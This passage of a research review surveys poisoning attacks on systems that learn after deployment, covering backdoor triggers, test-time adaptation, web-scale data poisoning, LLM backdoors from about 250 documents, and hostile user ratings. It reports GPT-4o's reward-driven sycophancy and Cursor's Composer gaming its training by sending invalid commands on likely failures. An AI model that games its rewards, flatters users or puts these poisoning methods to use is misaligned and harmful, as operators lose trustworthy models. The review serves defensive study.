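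A quick human check of the pool might catch crude blends of two photographs, but Carlini also made the intermediate images with an image generator, which can make each one look like a plausible photograph. This version of the attack worked in 9 of 10 trials with 1% poisoned data. A better defence compared how the model's predictions changed during training. Predictions for poisoned images closely followed those for other poisoned images, whereas predictions for ordinary images depended on many others. Filtering on this difference separated poisoned from clean data perfectly when the attack had worked, but it required training twice. Carlini expects later attacks to evade this defence.

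### Backdoors without labels

Carlini's attack changes the prediction for one chosen image. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, planted backdoors that work on any image carrying the trigger. They put the trigger on 500 images of the target class, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and trained with FixMatch and 250 human labels. Their highest reported average success rate was 96.9%. The attack failed when less than 0.6% of the training set was poisoned.

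The study also applies the attack to a model trained with the correct label for every image, so it directly tests how much human labels help against the attack. The table gives average attack success rates in percent.

| Poisoned images | Pseudo-labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger only | 73.7 | 32.9 |
| Trigger, image moderately distorted | 93.6 | 82.6 |

Correct labels more than halved the success of the simplest attack but did little against the stronger one. Distorting the images pushes the model to rely on the trigger, but with pseudo-labels, too much distortion weakens the attack. When Connor and Emanuele distorted the images heavily, the model assigned them to many different classes and learned to ignore the trigger. The same images made the attack more effective when their labels were fixed and correct, so pseudo-labels were safer for heavily distorted images.

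The backdoor's success rate stayed low for much of the training and then jumped, as poisoned images that the model had placed in other classes quickly moved to the target class. An operator who tested an early version of the model could easily miss the backdoor.

Connor and Emanuele call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the network's design. But they prepared the distorted images with a separate network trained on fully labelled data, which they concede an outsider is unlikely to have. A variant that blends images from different classes needs only a few examples and behaved similarly.

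The backdoor attack in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2023) needed less poisoned data. With 0.2% of the training data poisoned, or 100 images in CIFAR-10, it succeeded more than 80% of the time for most combinations of five learning methods and four image datasets. The paper's summary describes an attacker who knows nothing about the target system. In the experiments, however, the attacker knows the learning method and the task, but not the training data or the network's design.

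Earlier backdoor attacks mostly failed in the same setting. One of them, DeHiB, succeeded 36% of the time against FixMatch when the attacker knew the labelled data and 1% of the time otherwise. Shejwalkar and colleagues traced the failures to inconsistent pseudo-labels on images from the wrong class and to the heavy alterations used in training, which can crop out or cover a small trigger. Their own attack adds a trigger that survives these alterations to images that belong to the target class. The model learns to label those images correctly on its own. The smallest amount of poison that works therefore depends on the trigger, so the 0.6% in Connor and Emanuele's tests is not a safe limit for other attacks.

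Attacking pseudo-labelling requires far less access than the ALA attack, in which the attacker had to know the model's parameters. The attacker can start with ordinary images, because those are the ones the model will soon classify confidently.

The number of poisoned images used in training also differs. Connor and Emanuele's pool contained 500, and FixMatch could learn from every one that passed its confidence threshold. If an operator had instead chosen 250 images at random for human labelling and trained only on those, about two or three would have been poisoned. The human labels would have been correct in both cases, so in this comparison the small labelling budget protects the operator more than the annotators' judgement does.

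### How one user's inputs change another's predictions

With semi-supervised learning, an operator has some time to inspect the data before the model goes into use. Test-time adaptation updates the model while it is in use, so poisoned inputs can take effect immediately.

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature $z$ to

$$\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's mean and $\sigma$ its spread. In an ordinary deployed model, both numbers come from the training data and stay fixed. Many adaptation methods recompute them from the current batch of inputs. If fog lowers a feature in every image, it lowers the mean as well, and the subtraction removes much of the effect.

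The recalculation also makes each prediction depend on the rest of the batch. Suppose a batch holds 19 ordinary images on which some feature averages 1, and one image from an attacker on which it is 41. The attacker's image raises the batch mean from 1 to 3. An ordinary image with a value of 2 is now below the mean instead of above it, so the next layer receives a negative number instead of a positive one, even though the attacker hasn't changed that image. Real networks have many such layers, so small changes can build up across them.

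A method called TENT gives attackers a second way to influence the model. It adjusts the scaling parameters of the normalisation layers to lower the average entropy of the model's predictions on the batch. If the model gives an image probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, this tends to increase the 0.40, whether or not that class is right. An attacker's inputs can therefore cause harmful changes to the parameters, and these carry over to later batches.

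Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, mainly exploited the batch statistics. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted photographs described earlier, an attacker who controlled 5% of a batch could make the model give a chosen wrong answer for another user's image more than 92% of the time. But this attacker knew the model's current parameters and could see the other users' images, as a dishonest employee might.

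Methods that adapt to each image separately and then discard the changes avoid this problem, although Wu and colleagues note that these methods usually perform worse. Adapting to one image at a time does not protect a model if the changes persist, as the next attack shows.

### Attackers with less access

Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, assumed an attacker who sees neither the model's parameters nor its outputs, but knows what kind of data it was trained on. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and uses it to prepare poisoned images, aiming only to make the target model worse. Against a method that updates the model by having it predict how far each image has been rotated, ten poisoned images lowered accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%.

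The damage was much smaller, about 6 points, when poisoned images made up a tenth of a mixed stream. Ordinary inputs also keep adapting the model and probably undo some of the harm. The four defences that Cong and colleagues tried, including robust training, didn't stop the attacks.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that both of these studies overstated the danger. An outsider normally can't see other users' inputs or the parameters of a model that changes with every batch. An outsider also can't usually deliver all the poisoned inputs before anyone else uses the service, which they say Cong and colleagues' attacker does. The attacker in Su, Li and colleagues' own study knows the model's original parameters, which is realistic for a model built on a public one, but has to mix poisoned inputs into a stream of ordinary ones, and every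 query counts towards the attacker's limit.

Under these rules, existing attacks did less harm than the earlier work suggested. Su and colleagues then designed a stronger attack, in which the attacker keeps a copy of the original model and updates it using the answers to their own inputs. This worked about as well as knowing the current parameters. Moving averages, confidence thresholds, random changes to the inputs and occasional resets of some parameters appeared to make adaptation more robust. A confidence threshold alone is a weak defence, though, because it excludes poisoned inputs with high entropy but not those that the model classifies confidently and wrongly, which an attacker can use instead.

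*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that is harder to notice than earlier ones. When earlier attackers pushed one image towards a chosen label, similar images tended to get the same label, which became suspiciously common. The newer attack affects only inputs that carry a trigger, such as a patch on an object that another user photographs. It succeeded about 90% of the time, while the overall pattern of predictions stayed close to normal. The attacker doesn't see other users' inputs or know the adaptation method, but has the model's original parameters, and the attacker's inputs must arrive in the same batch as the victim's.

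The result is like a backdoor, except that the original model and its training data are clean, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack. Nguyen and Nguyen measured stealth with statistics that don't require labels, because an operator who uses test-time adaptation usually has none. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends test-time poisoning to federated systems, where adaptation is attractive because each client can personalise its own model with little computation.

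### Replacing the mean with the median

Replacing the mean with the median would limit the attacker's influence in the example with 19 ordinary images. A single extreme value can move the mean as far as the attacker likes, but it can't move the median beyond the range of the ordinary values. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) use the median as $\mu$ in batch normalisation, and prove that it stays within this range as long as the attacker controls less than half of the values.

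They tested this against a white-box attacker who knew the defence and could see the whole batch, including the correct labels. The table gives results in percent for adaptation that only recomputes the batch statistics. The attacker controlled a fifth of each batch for the two CIFAR datasets and a tenth for ImageNet-C.

| Images | Attack success, mean | Attack success, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
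|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 83.9 | 19.2 | 14.9 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 91.8 | 2.8 | 40.1 | 40.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 97.8 | 0.4 | 66.6 | 69.6 |

These improvements are large for a small change, and the median also helped all six other adaptation methods that Park and colleagues tried. When nobody attacked, the median lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by about three points. Against a defence by Wu and colleagues, which mixes the batch statistics with those from training, the attack succeeded 32% of the time on ImageNet-C.

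The proof shows that the attacker's influence on the centre is limited, but on CIFAR-10-C the attack succeeded 38% of the time when the attacker controlled 40% of the batch. MedBN still calculates the spread $\sigma$ with a mean, which extreme values can inflate. Park and colleagues tried using a median for the spread too, but it lowered accuracy substantially. The proof doesn't cover TENT's parameter updates, although MedBN reduced the success rate of attacks on TENT from 72% to 18% in the CIFAR-10-C test.

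Filtering out uncertain inputs worked badly. Poisoned images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards, because the model classified most of them with low entropy.

### Mixing pseudo-labels with human labels

Pseudo-labels can damage a model even without an attacker. If a detector confidently mistakes new malware for a harmless app and trains on that label, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake, which researchers call self-poisoning. In Alam and colleagues' tests on Windows programs, one self-training method ended up flagging 92% of benign files as malware.

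ADAPT, their own method, uses separate confidence thresholds for the two classes, because new malware tends to get lower confidence scores than new harmless apps. Each month it moves a class's threshold $\tau$ towards the model's average confidence $\mu$ on apps that it assigns to that class:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\tau$$

With a malware threshold of 0.70, an average confidence of 0.80 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the new threshold is 0.75. ADAPT also trains on altered copies of apps and on mixtures of two apps, which makes the model's confidence a better indicator of whether its prediction is correct.

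The table shows results for boosted trees on the two Android collections from the malware replays, with duplicates removed. All figures are percentages, and human labels were limited to 50 a month.

| Monthly update | AndroZoo F1 | APIGraph F1 | APIGraph malware missed | APIGraph false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 66.5 | 42.7 | 0.97 |
| ADAPT, no human labels | 57.1 | 73.2 | 22.2 | 2.26 |
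| Human labels, random apps | 62.5 | 79.2 | 24.2 | 0.98 |
| Human labels, uncertain apps | 81.3 | 88.7 | 15.8 | 0.36 |
| ADAPT and human labels, uncertain apps | 81.7 | 89.4 | 9.6 | 0.79 |

Updating the detector with pseudo-labels was clearly better than not updating it, but even 50 randomly chosen human labels a month gave a higher F1. Once the detector had human labels for its most uncertain apps, adding pseudo-labels raised F1 by less than a point. On APIGraph, they helped it catch more malware but doubled its false alarms. An operator who can get 50 human labels a month gains much more by choosing carefully which apps to label than by pseudo-labelling the rest.

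Alam and colleagues did not test poisoning, and they call targeted attacks an open problem. Malware can be disguised well enough that the detector confidently classifies it as benign, as in Herzog and colleagues' tests. Ordinary active learning leaves such malware out of the training set, but in the combined system it could pass the threshold for benign apps, and the detector would then train on it with the wrong label.

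The lower threshold for malware may allow a different attack. On APIGraph, the tuned thresholds for boosted trees were 0.70 for malware and 0.97 for benign apps. Alam and colleagues reason that developers of harmless apps have no motive to evade detection, so doubtful malware predictions are still worth using. But someone who wants a competitor's app flagged has a motive to submit harmless apps that look slightly malicious. Unlike in Lan and colleagues' attack, the attacker would not have to fool an antivirus engine, because the detector would assign the false label itself.

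### Which attacks a correct human label would stop

A correct label directly blocks attacks that depend on a wrong one. If an annotator labels the dog image in Carlini's attack as a dog, the model learns the correct label for the very image the attacker needs it to mislabel. The same applies to disguised malware.

However, the annotator has to see the item first. If 0.1% of a large pool is poisoned, a random check of 500 items will miss all the poison about 60% of the time. Selecting uncertain items might do better against Carlini's attack, because the model's confidence in the intermediate images starts low, but it would do worse against disguised malware that the detector confidently accepts.

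Correct labels do not prevent clean-label backdoors, which had an 82.6% success rate in Connor and Emanuele's comparison. Nor do they prevent the attack by Müller and Böttinger, whose colliding pictures did damage because annotators labelled them correctly.

Attacks through batch statistics don't need a label. A system such as WISE-ATTA could have a person label one image in each batch, but if it also recomputed the mean from every image in the batch, an attacker's inputs could change other users' predictions before the annotator had answered.

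## Recorded cases of deployed systems that learned from users or the open web

In almost all the attacks described so far, researchers poisoned their own models in laboratories. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited, consisting of measurements of how easily an outsider could change public training data and a few companies' accounts of systems that learned the wrong thing from their users.

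### Changing the pages that models train on

Publishers of many large image collections distribute only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Whoever owns an address at the time of download controls which picture the user receives. Web domains lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, would cost 60 dollars a year. They bought some lapsed domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

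They also replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of the collection and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. An attack meant to make a safety filter block a chosen picture worked more than 90% of the time.

Volunteers often undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but training sets use periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia, and a bad edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get changes to 6.5% of English articles into a copy. Limits on editing speed and bans on abusive accounts would probably keep a real attacker below that.

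Carlini and colleagues then looked for signs that someone had already carried out the domain attack. In a collection of 3.3 million pictures, they checked the domains that hosted more than ten of the pictures. Only one had both changed hands and changed its pictures, and its new owner was serving advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M. This negative result is useful because they knew what an attack would look like and searched for it, but it covers only one method of attack and two collections. For LAION-400M they could compare only numerical summaries of the pictures, which a careful attacker might leave almost unchanged.

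### How many poisoned documents are enough

A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model despite the large amount of text it trains on. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

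Larger models train on more clean text, but they also learn more from each example, which can offset the dilution of the poison. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. An operator who adapts a language model therefore can't rely on plenty of clean data to cancel the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples.

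Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. Souly and colleagues also put the documents directly into the training set and didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether web comments that praise one company over its rival can get into training data. Before training on web pages, developers filter them by scoring each page's content, much as an acquisition function does. Graf and colleagues inserted comments into saved copies of pages and ran them through a public filtering system. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance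 that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The real number could be much lower, because most of the loss comes from pages without comments, which an attacker could skip. It could also be higher, because some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't show.

Graf and colleagues then trained models on text in which 0.1% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) were poisoned. The table shows how many percentage points more often these models preferred the attacker's company than unpoisoned models did.

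| Parameters | After training on web text | After training as an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Assistant training removed most of the bias, especially in the larger models. A backdoor might last longer, since ordinary assistant training never includes its trigger.

### Spammers who vote on spam

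Gmail is the clearest recorded case of outsiders trying to corrupt a deployed model's training data. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 paper by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail's spam filter learned from users who clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Users reported only the filter's mistakes, so Google had to choose its other training examples from messages that nobody had reported. If 40% of recipients reported a new kind of spam and the system counted the other 60% as satisfied, most of its examples of that spam would have the wrong label. Google used several rules of thumb to avoid this, but the paper doesn't describe them.

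Taylor and colleagues also explain why Google didn't want to sort each user's spam folder by score. Sorting would have helped people find wanted mail, but spammers could have learned how the filter scored their messages by sending tests to their own accounts. In this report's terms, sorting would have given black-box attackers nearly grey-box access.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led Google's work against abuse, reports that the most advanced spam groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Anyone with an account could contribute labels, and Taylor and colleagues had already found spammers creating accounts by the thousand. Bursztein's post, which includes a chart of the attempts, is good evidence that they happened, but he doesn't report how many accounts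 took part or whether any extra spam got through.

These spammers attacked the labels rather than the selection of items to label. Bursztein's first recommendation is to limit how many training examples any user or internet address can contribute. Unlike the acquisition functions described earlier, this limit takes account of who sent an item. Spammers can get around it by buying more accounts, for which Bursztein describes a busy black market.

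### Tay

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 for people aged 18 to 24, though any Twitter user could send it messages. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began repeating users' offensive remarks within hours and later produced its own. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" (quoted in BBC's *Tay*).

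The public record doesn't settle whether Microsoft's chatbot Tay was poisoned, though people often cite it as an example. A chatbot can repeat an offensive message without learning anything from it. Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), doesn't explain whether the messages changed the model's parameters or how the system chose which messages to learn from.

### The GPT-4o update

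In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, caused harm without any attacker. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

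Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, and the model learns to flatter even if every user rated honestly.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but its results on standard tests looked good and the users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The trial was a poor safeguard because such trials also measure thumbs-up ratings, so they tend to favour the same flattery that the training rewarded.

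Any ChatGPT user could rate answers, and users chose which ones to rate. OpenAI doesn't say how it filtered or weighted the ratings. Its account is unusually detailed about the decisions that led to the release, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and publishes no data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the change came from ratings and how much from other parts of the update, such as changes to the model's memory of past conversations. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), mentions ratings as an ordinary part of OpenAI's training, so they may have influenced previous models too.

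### What hostile ratings could do

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what a single hostile user could achieve by only writing prompts and rating the answers, as any user can. The attacker got the model to state a falsehood some of the time, then rated the false answers up and the true ones down.

Most of the experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of them from the attacker. In a multiple-choice test, the share of answers that accepted a false claim about an imaginary animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to 81%. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, it was still 73%, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

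The attack was much less effective at making the model state false facts in response to open questions. In most settings the model went back to its original answers, and it gave the false answer only 16% of the time even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile. The attack worked better for insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model between two behaviours it already has is easier than overriding facts it has learned. They also tried another common training method and describe its results as comparable, but the multiple-choice effect with that method was only about 11%.

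The attack is most effective when the model is evenly split between the true and false answers, because a rating then has the most room to change its behaviour. Uncertainty sampling would favour those same conversations, so a company that used it to choose which conversations to learn from might pick the attacker's first. Hillel and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained on all the ratings.

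Other recent experiments point to similar problems with selection. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) studies language models that keep learning from a stream of claims, some of them planted. As its title indicates, selecting claims only because they are improbable under the model teaches it falsehoods, presumably because many lies are improbable too. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested a rule for choosing which notes an AI agent keeps in memory. When the rule considered only how useful a note seemed, planted notes succeeded about 80% of the time, at least as often as when the agent kept everything. Considering each note's origin as well reduced this to zero, although the protection weakened when attackers could forge the origin.

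A hostile user may not need ratings to influence a model. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) found that a chat model that updated itself on each user's messages was more likely to comply with a later harmful request than one with fixed parameters.

### Training on live traffic

Some developers now retrain models on users' behaviour within hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accept and reject. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported that Cursor also trains its coding assistant, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In a trial with users, this training made Composer's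 edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

Cursor at first discarded any training example in which its model, Composer, had sent an invalid command to one of its software tools. Discarded examples brought no penalty, so Composer learned to send an invalid command on tasks that it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

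Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to hide in live use than in simulated training, because people with work to do will object. That is plausible for users who want good code, but a hostile user, a case the post doesn't discuss, could reward the model for writing insecure code. Cursor tests each version before release, but those tests could miss a backdoor.

Retraining this quickly may still be unusual. A speaker from Applied Compute, which sells this kind of training, said at the AI Engineer conference (2026) that many enterprises could supply only old records, while others were beginning to update models as they served customers. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2026) describes a more cautious process for a corporate AI agent, with human feedback and staged releases. Research on choosing what to learn from feedback mostly looks at the feedback's content. For example, *Different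 Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) separates comments that should change a model's default behaviour from those that apply only in certain situations or should not be used for training.

None of these developers describes using an acquisition function of the kind defined earlier. They have less need for one because users' reactions provide labels without separate annotation.

### Has anyone attacked an acquisition function?

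No public case appears to show a real attacker designing items so that a deployed system would choose them for labelling. The Gmail spammers supplied false labels, and Tay's users sent it messages directly. Composer learned to exploit a rule for choosing training examples during its own training, without an outside attacker. In the SageMaker trial, researchers attacked their own model, and the apps that drew false malware labels on VirusTotal targeted antivirus engines.

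This absence is some evidence that such attacks are uncommon. That would be unsurprising, because the laboratory attacks that strongly influenced selection needed detailed knowledge of the model or a very large number of queries. A spammer who can click "Not Spam" can influence the filter much more easily.

But the absence of public reports is weak evidence about whether such an attack would work or has already happened. Operators may never notice a successful backdoor, and those who do have little reason to publish the details. Outsiders can't search a private pool the way Carlini and colleagues searched public image collections. If each attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 36% chance of hearing about none of them after 20 attacks. If the chance were 50%, hearing about none would be almost impossible.

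Better records would make the absence more informative. An operator could store the score and source of every item selected for labelling, then check whether a few accounts supplied an unusually large share of the highest-scoring items. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests watching user ratings for sudden surges from one region and for ratings that arrive at fixed intervals, which often come from automated accounts.

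## Proofs and tests of protection when part of the pool is hostile

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that discarding every strange-looking item from a pool suspected of containing poison works against active learning, because those are also the items a model needs to adapt.

Suppose a shop's pool holds 10,000 photographs, of which 500 show newly stocked fruit and 50 carry an attacker's trigger. A filter flags 90% of the poisoned photographs, 80% of the new fruit and 2% of everything else. It therefore flags 45 poisoned photographs, 400 of new fruit and 189 others, so about 7% of the flagged photographs are poisoned. If the operator discards them all, the model loses four fifths of the new fruit, the examples it most needs, and five poisoned photographs remain in the pool. If the operator sends them to annotators instead, the poisoned share of the labelled data is 14 times that of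 the pool.

Even if a more discriminating filter flagged only 10% of the new fruit, about five in six of the photographs it flagged would not be poisoned, because poisoned photographs are so rare. *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026), which proposes a new selection rule, recommends removing outliers as a defence against poisoning. That advice suits a model whose data hardly change, but it would seriously harm a model that has to learn new classes.

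Monitoring the whole stream has a similar problem. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, argue that existing drift detectors can't distinguish a real change from one that an attacker has faked. A faked change can make a system adapt when it shouldn't, or slow its adaptation to a real change. Their detector is a neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and flags drift when its reconstruction error changes. Its training method limits the influence of corrupted items. They report that it was robust on streams with full and with sparse labels. But their attacker injects false data to imitate a change, whereas a clean-label attacker can hide correctly labelled items inside a real one.

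### Mixing selection rules

An operator can also leave the pool alone and change how the model chooses items from it. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) tested this on a linear support vector machine in *Adversarial Learning*. (This is David Miller, not the Brad Miller of the 2014 attack mentioned earlier.) The model requests one label per round, and uncertainty sampling always chooses the item closest to the boundary.

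The attacker in this study knows the labelled items, the pool and the current boundary, and adds one item to the pool in each round. The attacker first moves copies of all the known items straight onto the boundary, where the model is completely uncertain, then adds the copy with the lowest expected utility, an estimate of how often the retrained model would be right. The estimate uses true labels where they exist and the current model's probabilities elsewhere.

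Uncertainty sampling selected the attacker's item every time. In a toy problem with 190 unlabelled points in two dimensions, this tilted the boundary and raised the error for about the first 15 labels, but the model then recovered. Once the boundary was nearly right, further points placed on it may have helped to refine it. The damage lasted much longer on the task of telling handwritten 5s from 6s using 784 pixel values, where the attack turned uncertainty sampling from the best selection rule into the worst.

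Miller and colleagues then mixed two rules. The model took the item with the highest expected utility with probability $p$, and the most uncertain item otherwise. Under attack, accuracy improved steadily as $p$ rose from 0.25 to 0.75, and at 0.75 the error on the digits fell quickly. Without an attack, the choice of $p$ made little difference. Expected utility alone did worse because it picked too many items from one class and settled on a poorer boundary. Random selection withstood the attack on both tasks, but it learned less well than the mixed rules on the toy problem and did poorly on the digits when there was no attack.

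This is good evidence that a predictable rule is easier to attack, but the test favoured the defence. The attacker chose items with the lowest expected utility, so a rule that selects for the highest was almost certain to avoid them. An attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor might instead submit items that change the model a lot. The pools were also tiny, and the results are averages over ten runs.

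However, the choice of annotator helped the attacker. For the digit images, the annotator was another support vector machine, trained on all the data, which had to label every image as a 5 or a 6. Some of the attacker's images were one digit superimposed on the other, and a person might have refused to label them.

Miller and colleagues also criticise the 2014 attack. It assumes that the attacker knows the true probability of every combination of input and label, which even an insider wouldn't know. It also assumes that the attacker knows the exact boundary after every round, which would take intensive probing in the short time between rounds. The number of probes grows with the number of input features, and the 2014 example had only two. The attack's success also seems to depend on an annotator who mislabels the attacker's items. The 2017 attack needs neither wrong labels nor the true probabilities,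 but its attacker still knows the boundary in every round, so that part of the criticism applies to it too.

### How much poison still gets through

Random selection is the simplest rule to mix with uncertainty sampling, and the worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose the operator has a budget of $B$ labels, chooses a share $q$ of them at random, and gives the rest to the highest-scoring items. If a fraction $r$ of the pool is poisoned and the attacker can fill all the top places, the expected number of poisoned labels is about

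$$(1-q)B + qBr$$

With 100 labels, three quarters of them chosen at random, and 0.5% of the pool poisoned, the worst case is about 25 poisoned examples per batch. That counts all 25 non-random picks and an average of 0.4 among the random ones. Mixing cuts the worst case from 100 to about 25, but entirely random selection would give an average of only 0.5. The attack on house numbers succeeded with about 29 poisoned images in the whole training set, so a few rounds with 25 each could be enough.

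Raising $q$ reduces the risk further, and may lower accuracy less than one would expect. In the malware replays, CITADEL scored 77.7% on LAMDA with 400 chosen labels a month and 73.8% with 100. An operator who used 300 of 400 labels on random apps would still have 100 for chosen ones, and might lose only about four points. The loss would be even smaller on data where active selection barely beats random choice.

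Adding more rules to the mixture makes selection harder to predict but does not remove the problem. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, favours drawing at random from several rules, such as picking the most uncertain item, the most unusual item or a random one. This also helps with other goals, such as finding new classes. But an attacker can make an item both uncertain and unusual, so that it ranks high under two of the rules.

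### How far an attacker can drag a model

A proof can cover every attack that satisfies its assumptions, whereas an experiment shows only what one attack did. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved limits on attacks against one of the simplest models that keep adapting. This detector flags any new point that lies farther than a fixed radius from the centre, which is the average of its training points, and it trains on every point it accepts. An attacker who wants it to accept a malicious point outside the radius can send points just inside the radius in that direction. The detector accepts each one, and the centre moves towards the malicious point.

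The number of points an attacker needs to move the detector's centre depends on how much old data the detector discards. If it keeps all its data, each new point has less weight than the one before. After $i$ attack points on top of $n$ original ones, the centre has moved by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii. With 1,000 original points, the attacker needs about 1,720 to move the centre by one radius and about 19,100 to move it by three.

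A detector that never discards points is slow to follow real changes. If it instead keeps a fixed number of points $n$, an attacker who adds $i$ points can move the centre by $i/n$ radii, so with $n = 1{,}000$, moving it three radii takes only 3,000 points. This holds whether the detector discards the oldest point or a random one. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the point nearest to the new one, which was even less secure in simulations with many features.

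All these figures assume that the attacker supplies every new point. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of them and the rest come from ordinary users, whose average stays at the original centre. On average, each new point pushes the centre outwards by $\nu/n$ radii, while the ordinary points pull it back by $(1-\nu)D/n$, where $D$ is how far it has already moved. The two balance when

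$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker with 5% of the data can therefore move the centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts.

As the centre moves, the detector starts to reject some ordinary points, which raises the attacker's share of the accepted ones. Kloft and Laskov deal with this by limiting the false-alarm rate. If it exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the operator reloads a safe version of the detector and pauses the updates. The bound then becomes

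$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

For an attacker with 5% of the data and a limit of 0.5% false alarms, it rises only from 0.053 to 0.058.

A test of the theory used 2,950 real requests to a web server and 20 kinds of attack on such servers. With full control of the new data, the attacker could get each kind accepted after replacing at most 35% of the training points. For an attacker who controlled only part of the new data, the theory's formula predicted that the share needed would be between 5.5% and 15.2%, depending on the kind of attack. In a simulation of the kind with the 15.2% prediction, the attack failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the data and succeeded at 16%.

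Active selection weakens this guarantee, because $\nu$ is the attacker's share of the training data, not of the pool. In the ALA experiments, poison made up 0.5% of the pool, 4.5% of the labelled items and about 45% of the first batch. For these shares, the formula gives 0.005, 0.047 and 0.82 radii. ALA attacked a classifier, so the figures only illustrate the size of the effect. Still, an operator who calculated the risk from the attacker's share of the pool would underestimate it badly.

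Distribution shift also weakens the proof's guarantee. The proof relies on ordinary data pulling the centre back to where it started. If the ordinary data are shifting too, they no longer do this, and the false-alarm rate may rise even without an attack.

### Attackers who respond to each update

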